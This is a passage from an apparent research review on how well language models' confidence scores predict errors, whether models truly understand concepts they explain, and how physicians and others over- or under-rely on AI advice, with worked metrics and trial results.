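Longer tasks may need a score for every step. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. This is about the same as in cases A and B, but here checking any single step would help little, since making one step certain would raise the overall chance only to 63%.

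Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested step-by-step confidence with four models. Each model split a task into steps, scored every step and then gave a final rating. For GPT-5.2 mini, the resulting confidence scores predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For the two open models, the method produced substantially better confidence scores than simply asking for a rating. These results concern the final answer, so they don't show whether the step with the lowest score contained the mistake.

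Step scores can also miss a mistake in the plan. In case A, a model that had chosen the wrong test could list nine steps of calculation, score each at 99% and carry out every one correctly. The scores can reflect the risk of a wrong test only if the list includes the choice of test as a step. Multiplying the scores gives the right probability that every step is correct only if each score assumes that the earlier steps are correct. If a model scores each step in isolation, and a single misconception would make several of them wrong, the product will be too low.

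### Ratings of effort and ability

Models can also rate more than their confidence. In the main part of their study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 12 models questions from 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and social reasoning. After each answer, the model rated its effort, ability, understanding and confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals. All the ratings except confidence come from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate situations. The researchers tested only whether a model's ratings predicted its mistakes, and did not assume that it experiences effort.

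Another rating was usually a better predictor than confidence. Using the best single rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC on the standard tasks by an average of 0.101 for proprietary models and 0.084 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 0.067 and 0.089. The best rating was most often effort or ability, while pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance were much less useful.

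These gains somewhat overstate what a user would get, because the researchers identified the best rating after seeing which answers were wrong, while a user would have to choose one in advance. Across 17 overlapping task categories, always using the effort rating gave an average AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.664 for confidence. Choosing the best rating for each category gave 0.710.

Effort ratings worked best for most reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings did better on recall. This is plausible, since recalling a wrong date takes no more effort than recalling the right one. The researchers also sorted the tasks by the type of knowledge required. The table shows the AUROC of each rating, with all the models' answers pooled.

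| Type of knowledge | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.825 | 0.683 | Ability, 0.856 |
| Conceptual | 0.642 | 0.698 | Effort, 0.698 |
| Procedural | 0.681 | 0.769 | Effort, 0.769 |

Confidence scores seem least useful for conceptual questions, but the category labels do not match the distinction between conceptual and procedural understanding in mathematics teaching. Three language models assigned the labels, with only moderate agreement. The conceptual group includes recognising emotions and guessing the meaning of Japanese characters drawn with text symbols. The factual group contains just four tasks. Choosing the right formula for a physics problem counts as procedural because, under the scheme, knowing when to use a method is part of knowing the method. Both halves of the doctor's problem would therefore be procedural.

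Some of the advantage of effort ratings may come from how models use the scale. Models gave the highest confidence rating to 37.3% of their answers but the lowest effort rating to 6.0%, so fewer answers tied at the favourable end of the effort scale. Averaging all seven ratings predicted mistakes less well than confidence alone. Learned combinations of the ratings did better, but a developer needs answers already checked for correctness to build one.

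Rating effort before answering also helped some models decide which hard questions to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 35.2% of the questions it answered right if it rated its confidence first, and 39.4% if it rated effort first. Gemini 3 Flash rarely declined under any condition, and its accuracy hardly changed.

On reasoning tasks, an effort rating may therefore be a better warning than a confidence score, but it does not show where the problem is. A model could rate its effort at 8 out of 10 in both case A and case B.

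### Whether correct work shows understanding

A model that chooses the paired test and computes it correctly might have followed a memorised rule, "same patients twice, paired test", that would not help with a more unusual study. Similarly, a teacher can't tell from a correct solution alone whether a student understands the method. A percentage for "this student understands" has no definite meaning until somebody decides what would count as understanding.

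*Why We Care About Understanding*, a 2026 philosophy paper, suggests testing whether someone understands a principle by asking them to explain it, to say what would happen if something were different, or to tackle an especially hard case. A teacher could also ask a student to find the mistake in someone else's work. These tests can give very different results.

Suppose 100 students have solved the same equations correctly. Of these, 80 can explain why the method works, 60 can apply it to an unfamiliar problem and 50 can spot when someone has misused it, but only 35 can do all three. If a system gives each student an 80% chance of understanding the method, its estimate is perfectly calibrated when understanding means being able to explain it, but 45 points too high when understanding requires all three abilities.

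Experts disagree about which tests show understanding. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues accept that people can have conceptual knowledge without being able to put it into words, so requiring an explanation would fail some students who do understand. *Why We Care About Understanding* ties understanding to a mental model that reflects the structure of the subject, and a teacher can only infer that model from what a student does. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models can do many reasoning tasks by imitation, without understanding, although their reasoning remains brittle. On that view, a language model could pass many of a teacher's tests and still not understand the subject.

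### Explaining a concept and using it

Chatbots are good at explaining concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when a correct explanation is good evidence of understanding. Its argument starts from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and also write faulty haikus. An examiner therefore needs only a few well-chosen questions to rule out the usual misunderstandings.

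The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, f* the correct one and S the keystone. Then, for every interpretation that people actually hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every question x in S, then f = f*

The inference can fail if a language model misunderstands a concept in ways that people don't. The model may then answer every question in S correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

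"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example to order, and equally often when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.

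In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Asking a model to use a concept in a few questions, as well as to explain it, only modestly improved predictions of how the model would do on further questions. A professional who tries a chatbot on two or three examples may therefore learn less about it than she would about a trainee tested the same way.

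Newer models show a similar gap on a different kind of task. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on 400 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The models were also asked to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, create a pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output. For three of the five models, the table shows how often each solved the ordinary puzzle and how often it passed all five additional tests.

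| Model | Ordinary puzzle | All five additional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Claude was far ahead of Kimi on the ordinary puzzle, but the two were level on the stricter standard. Some of the drop comes from having to pass every test, since a model that passed each of five independent tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests and in 20.2% with one kind of test repeated five times, so much of the shortfall on these puzzles seems to come from inconsistent performance on the same kind of test.

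Models also often contradicted rules for which they had written correct programs. Most of the models ran with little reasoning effort, so their results may understate what they can do.

Neither study measured how often people who can state a rule go on to misuse it. Mancoridis and colleagues instead gave examples of errors that, in their judgment, nobody who understood the concept would make. This weakens their argument, which depends on models failing in ways that people do not. The studies show that models can explain a concept correctly and still misuse it, but not how much more often they do this than people.

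The size of the gap also varies. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could recognise what characters in a story know or believe, and then apply that knowledge. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another set, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model scored 7.3 points higher on application than on recognition. Some of the changes the researchers tried, including prompts for step-by-step reasoning, closed part of the gap.

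A confidence score that is accurate for explanations may be much too high for applications. Suppose a developer calibrated a chatbot on definitions like those in Mancoridis and colleagues' study, and the chatbot gave every answer a confidence score of 94%. If it kept that score when users asked it to apply the concepts, the score would be about 21 points too high for judging examples and 34 points too high for producing or editing them. The study did not collect confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether real models lower their scores for the harder tasks. A developer would have to test this.

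If a trainee can explain why patients with failing kidneys need a lower dose of cefepime, a pharmacist can reasonably expect the trainee to notice a dose that is too high. The same explanation from a chatbot is weaker evidence that the dose it gives is right.

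## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A pharmacist over-relies on a chatbot when she follows incorrect advice, and under-relies on it when she rejects correct advice. To measure either, researchers need to know which advice was correct and what she would have done without it. Many studies record something easier to measure, such as how often people agree with a system or how much they say they trust it.

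### Agreement and trust

Agreement is a poor measure of over-reliance because a good user should agree with correct advice. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 dosing questions and gets 90 right. One pharmacist accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Her colleague accepts all 10 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other 10. Both agree with the chatbot 90% of the time, but the first pharmacist makes no mistakes and her colleague makes 20.

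Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and people who trust advice about equally can differ in how often they follow it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program. About half also saw which words had influenced the program. When their own first answer was wrong and the advice was right, this group switched to the right answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group. Average trust in the program was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

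Self-reports carry some information about reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on a system more also agreed with it more, but their ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement. But *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a case in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, yet relied on it just as much.

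### Answering twice

Researchers usually have people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again, to find out what they would have done without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this two-step design in 20. Most of the evidence comes from people with no special training, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the design with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their first answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose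 from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one did worse.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The counts below follow from the study's totals.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | What the physician did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Kept a right answer that CORA shared |
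| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Dropped a right answer that CORA shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Switched to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Rejected right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Found the right answer despite wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Stayed wrong |

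The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Six of those 23 cases were not over-reliance, because CORA had given the same right answer as the physician.

Over-reliance would have looked much more common if the study had not recorded physicians' answers before they saw the advice. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician's final answer was wrong in 61 of them (66%). Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, all 61 would count as over-reliance. But in 44 of the 61, the physician was already wrong before seeing the advice, which may have reinforced the error but did not cause it.

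Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. They use two measures for the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people kept when the advice was wrong.

RAIR = 110 ÷ (110 + 61) = 64.3%

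RSR = 31 ÷ (31 + 17) = 64.6%

The ideal is 100% on both measures. Someone who always followed the advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse. The physicians distinguished right advice from wrong, switching to right advice 64% of the time and giving in to wrong advice 35% of the time.

Reporting both RAIR and RSR shows whether people have become better at judging advice or only more willing to accept it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, explanations shown beside confidence scores lowered RAIR but raised RSR. An overall figure can hide these differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by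 2 to 4 points, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

RAIR and RSR are also limited because they use only some of the decisions, 219 of the 736 in the physicians' case. And they don't distinguish a physician who read the cited passage carefully from one who just copied CORA's answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of all measures based on outcomes and recommends studying how people behave while they use the system.

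### Automation bias and conservatism bias

Some researchers express the same behaviour as odds. For each of the eight combinations, they divide the number of decisions that fit it by the number that don't. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) used these combinations in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to study how far a system sways human judgment. The formulas below appear in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues.

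Automation bias = odds of giving up a right answer after wrong advice ÷ odds of keeping it

Conservatism bias = odds of keeping a wrong answer after right advice ÷ odds of correcting it

For the physicians, automation bias is (17/719) ÷ (31/705), or 0.54, and conservatism bias is (61/675) ÷ (110/626), or 0.51. A value below 1 means the helpful response was more common than the harmful one.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to four studies of clinicians. They call conservatism bias "self-anchoring bias". Clinicians in two of the studies agreed with the system at almost the same rate but relied on it in very different ways.

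| Study | Agreement | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| 7 orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The radiologists almost never gave in to wrong advice, but they also usually rejected advice that would have corrected them, while the orthopaedists usually accepted such corrections. The X-ray study used only 12 images, so its figures are rough.

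Campagner and colleagues prefer the odds to RSR partly because the odds formula uses every decision, which they expect to make estimates more precise. The gain is small here, since the automation bias of 0.54 still depends on 17 harmful changes and 31 cases of resistance. Under their formula, automation bias is 1 when RSR is 50% and grows without limit as RSR approaches zero, although they state that it is 1 when RSR is zero.

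### Weight of advice

A pharmacist who is choosing a dose can move part of the way towards a chatbot's figure, which right-or-wrong measures don't capture. Weight of advice measures how far she moves:

Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If she first chooses 2 g a day, the chatbot recommends 4 g, and she settles on 3 g, the weight is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

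The weight doesn't show whether changing her answer made it more accurate. The change introduced an error if the right dose is 2 g, but halved her error if it is 4 g. The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer. And because it ignores direction, moving away from the advice to 1 g would also give 0.5.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study, uses a version that divides by the sum of two distances: from the first answer to the final answer, and from the final answer to the advice. This keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The move to 3 g still scores 0.5, but the move to 1 g scores 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, the average normalized weight was 0.51, so experts gave the system's figures about as much weight as their own. The advice influenced them more under time pressure. Whether that was over-reliance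 depends on how accurate the system was compared with the experts.

### Comparing people with the best use of the same information

People may be unable to reach an RAIR and an RSR of 100%, because a case may contain no sign that the advice is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. In each case, this decision-maker picks either the person's own answer or the system's advice, whichever has the higher expected payoff.

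The baseline is the accuracy of always using whichever source is better on average. For the physicians, that source was CORA, which alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. With CORA's help, the physicians were right in 82.6%. It made them more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied it every time.

The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result. It is hard to calculate because nobody knows how much the details of a case reveal about the right answer. Guo and colleagues obtain an upper limit by assuming that the details always reveal it. For the physicians, this limit is 692 right answers out of 736 decisions (94.0%), because both the physician and CORA were wrong in the other 44.

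The physicians got 608 right, 84 fewer than this limit. The framework divides such a shortfall into two parts:

- **Reliance loss** comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, the physicians ended up following CORA 127 times, although it was right 171 times. Even with perfect judgment about which 127 pieces of advice to follow, they would have missed 44 corrections.
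- **Discrimination loss** comes from following the system in the wrong cases. It accounts for the other 40 answers, including the six right answers that physicians dropped although CORA agreed with them.

By this standard, the physicians under-relied on CORA overall, even though they abandoned 17 correct answers because of it. A hospital that looked only at those 17 answers might tell its staff to trust CORA less, which could lower average accuracy.

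The balance between the two losses can be quite different in other settings. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused little loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have helped much.

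Payoffs can also reflect how much harm different errors do, which RAIR and RSR leave out. If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have corrected 61 more wrong answers and overturned 25 more right ones. Always copying CORA would have been better if all errors were equally bad, but worse if overturning a right answer did more than about 2.4 times (61 ÷ 25) as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place.

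The two-step design may change how people behave. Someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, or may use the second attempt to think again. At work, a pharmacist might see the chatbot's dose before she has thought of her own. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and those who saw it at once. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the study and found that the baseline and benchmark differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean that both groups used the advice equally well.

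Chanda and colleagues had no group that answered twice without help, so they could not separate the effect of CORA from the effect of a second look. One clue is that no physician found the right answer on the second attempt when the physician and CORA were both wrong at first.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

To show when physicians accepted advice, the table divides the RAIR and RSR cases by whether the physician rated at least one cited passage as supporting CORA's answer.

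| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support the advice, physicians were 43 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 57 percentage points more likely to give in to wrong advice. They gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, and in 15 of those cases the passage had seemed to support it.

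It was still reasonable for the physicians to take the citations into account. When only one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at first, it was CORA 84% of the time if a passage seemed supportive and 67% of the time if none did. But a usually reliable sign makes people less careful in the cases where it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question, and that the physicians could not reliably tell these passages from the ones that contained it.

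The same reasoning applies to anything that makes advice more convincing, including a high confidence score. If a chatbot gives both right and wrong answers a score of 90%, and this leads people to accept more of its advice, RAIR will rise and RSR will fall. Accuracy may still improve, because a good system gives right advice much more often than wrong advice. Suppose every piece of CORA's advice had come with a passage that seemed supportive, and the physicians had accepted advice at the rates in that column of the table. They would have corrected about 131 wrong answers instead of 110, and given up about 31 right answers after wrong advice instead of 17. Their average accuracy would have been slightly higher, but they would have been much worse at catching the assistant's mistakes. A signal avoids this trade-off only to the extent that it appears on right answers and not on wrong ones,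 which is what discrimination measures.

That calculation assumes that the citations caused the difference, which the study can't establish because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages. Physicians judged support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her first answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. Wrong answers to some questions may also have looked plausible whatever the citations said.

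RSR is also based on only 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals are far apart, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic.

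The setting also differed from a clinic. The physicians answered written exam questions, could not look anything up and did not see which guideline or textbook a passage came from. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could host itself but far from the strongest available.

### What readers believe about an answer

RAIR and RSR measure what people do with advice. Another approach is to ask how likely they think an answer is to be right, and compare their beliefs with the model's own confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define two differences between them:

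- The **calibration gap** is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely readers' confidence in its answers does. The researchers compare the two ECE values.
- The **discrimination gap** is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well readers' confidence does. The researchers compare the two AUROC values.

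The pharmacy chatbot's 90% and 70% scores had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.57. Suppose pharmacists read its 1,000 answers without the scores and judge each one 95% likely to be right. Since 76% are right, the pharmacists' ECE is 0.19. Their AUROC is 0.5 because they rate every answer the same. The calibration gap is therefore 0.13 (0.19 − 0.06), and the discrimination gap is 0.07 (0.57 − 0.5).

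Steyvers and colleagues measured the gaps with members of the public, who read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants did not see the models' token confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The AUROC for participants' own beliefs about the answers was only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy, especially on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

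These models are old, and most participants lacked expert knowledge of the questions. A specialist might recognise errors that the model made with high confidence, which would reverse the discrimination gap. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses a similar term, "discriminative gap", for a weakness in the model alone, whose confidence does not fully separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

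A narrower gap does not guarantee better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, both gaps shrank, but participants did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Participants could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they seldom knew enough to replace them with correct ones.

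## What people do when they see a confidence score

People tend to follow advice more readily when it carries a high confidence score, whether or not the advice is right. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people worked on puzzles and photographs. Experiments with professionals have mostly involved physicians, and few of them showed a confidence score beside a language model's answer. Several of the experiments with professionals found that experts also ignore advice that would have corrected them.

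### How people read the number

Warren and colleagues studied chatbot users in the United States in three stages during 2025. They interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 adults and ran an experiment with 5,151.

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence would mean. The table lists four of their interpretations and what a pharmacist who sees "85% confident" beside a dose might conclude from each.

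| Reading of "85% confident" | What the pharmacist would conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | She should check if an error would do enough harm |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Some detail is probably wrong, such as the interval |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The dose is about as reliable as the source |
| The system has already verified the answer | She does not need to check |

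People interpret confidence scores in different ways, and only one interpretation, the chance that the answer is right, matches what calibration measures. The most dangerous mistake is to take the score as a sign that the model has verified its answer, because people then see no reason to check it themselves. One interviewee said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked and would not do so herself. Several people switched between interpretations during their interview. The interviews covered eight young members of the public, so we can't tell from them how common each interpretation is or whether pharmacists share them.

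In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% said the same about legal advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave.

In the experiment, the researchers showed each person a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some people saw a high or low confidence label, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and others saw source icons, sources with matching wording or no signal.

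On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The confidence signal therefore affected their judgment about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. People gave percentages the lowest trust ratings of any display, although most interviewees had said they preferred them to labels.

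When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between displays disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the fall was larger if the chatbot had shown high confidence. But a pharmacist has to act before she knows whether a dose is right, so the ratings from before the reveal are more relevant to her decision. Those ratings are still only impressions of a screenshot, since nobody in the experiment had to use the answer.

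Wording also affects how much people believe an answer. Steyvers and colleagues had models explain their answers in nine styles, combining three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. The least certain explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure the answer is A", and the most certain with "I am sure the answer is A". According to UC Irvine's summary (2025), people's confidence in an answer rose with each increase in stated certainty.

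The researchers found the benefit of matched wording by selecting, from these results, the explanations whose stated certainty fitted the model's token confidence. No group used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. Participants also saw no percentages, so the experiment leaves open whether a score of 60% would outweigh the confidence that people gain from a long explanation.

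### How scores change decisions

Fregosi and colleagues measured decisions rather than impressions by giving 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice that appeared to come from an AI system, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right for exactly half the puzzles, whereas participants in a pilot test solved only about 26% on their own.

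Each piece of advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence instead of a percentage. The researchers preferred labels because people disagree about what percentages mean. For example, one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence, and another had treated it as medium.

In this experiment, a label counted as calibrated if it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, and as miscalibrated if it was the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the other five had a medium label.

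Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with calibrated labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points with miscalibrated labels (0 to 4).

These figures compare two extremes. In the calibrated part of the experiment, advice with a high label was always right and advice with a low label was always wrong, an AUROC of 1 that no real system achieves. In the miscalibrated part, the labels were reversed, for an AUROC of 0. A real chatbot's scores would fall somewhere between, so the 20 points are not an estimate of what ordinary recalibration would achieve.

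The results for each label show more directly what people did. Automation bias reflects giving in to wrong advice, and conservatism bias reflects rejecting correct advice. For both, a value above 1 again means that the harmful response was more common.

| Label on the advice | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

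People were more likely to follow wrong advice when it had a high confidence label, and they usually rejected correct advice when it had a low one. The paper's figures for calibrated and miscalibrated labels are almost the same numbers rearranged, because wrong advice with a high label is miscalibrated by definition. The benefit of calibration therefore came from people's habit of following advice with high labels and rejecting advice with low ones, which works well only when the labels are accurate.

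Every piece of advice had a label, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than no labels. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so differences in puzzle difficulty could explain some of the difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, showed confidence as percentages and used smaller errors in the scores. They asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs from three options. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

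| Average confidence score | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate on average) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An average error of ten points in either direction removed roughly two-fifths of the benefit. Errors of this size are realistic, because the language models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average.

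Most people didn't notice that the scores were wrong. Only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognised that they were too high, and 29% of those who saw deflated scores recognised that they were too low. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may sense miscalibration without being able to explain it, because their participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice. But the ratings were close, at 2.21 and 2.09 on a four-point scale, and they are indirect evidence, whereas Li and colleagues asked people directly about calibration.

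Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time they told participants whether the scores were too high, too low or accurate, and gave feedback on every practice task. About three-quarters of the people shown inaccurate scores now recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. People who saw inflated scores followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their overall results did not improve significantly.

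A hospital that finds its chatbot's confidence scores are ten percentage points too high may therefore do better to correct them than to warn its staff. Staff who are warned about the scores may also become less willing to trust the doses the chatbot recommends.

### Physicians and wrong advice from ChatGPT

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences and several hospitals in Pakistan ran two randomised trials of how physicians respond to errors in ChatGPT's advice. The physicians in both trials had already trained in using AI.

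The earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows how much such errors can matter when there is no confidence score. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the rest could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three cases. The physicians did not have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

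Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the participants' reasoning, including their choice of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

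If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, because the 14-point figure is an average over twice as many cases. But part of that loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice, and the trial can't separate the two because no group worked without ChatGPT. The physicians also did not first answer on their own, so the trial can't show how many of them the errors misled.

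The later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy by giving 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numeric accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light.

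The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). The interval ranges from a benefit a hospital might not notice to one as large as the entire loss in the earlier trial.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, an average rating of 78% would produce a red light, while 82% and 99% would both produce orange. The colours are therefore deliberately cautious and show little of the detail in the number beside them.

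This trial comes closest to the pharmacist's situation, because professionals saw a confidence score beside a language model's answer. But they also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the benefit could have come partly or wholly from a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The trial also took its score from three models, whereas the pharmacist's 90% comes from the chatbot that wrote the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher percentages to answers presented as their own.

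Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. If researchers alter a sound recommendation, other models can compare it with what they would have recommended. But when a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one and rate the recommendation highly. The light could then turn orange, or even green, when the physician most needs it to be red.

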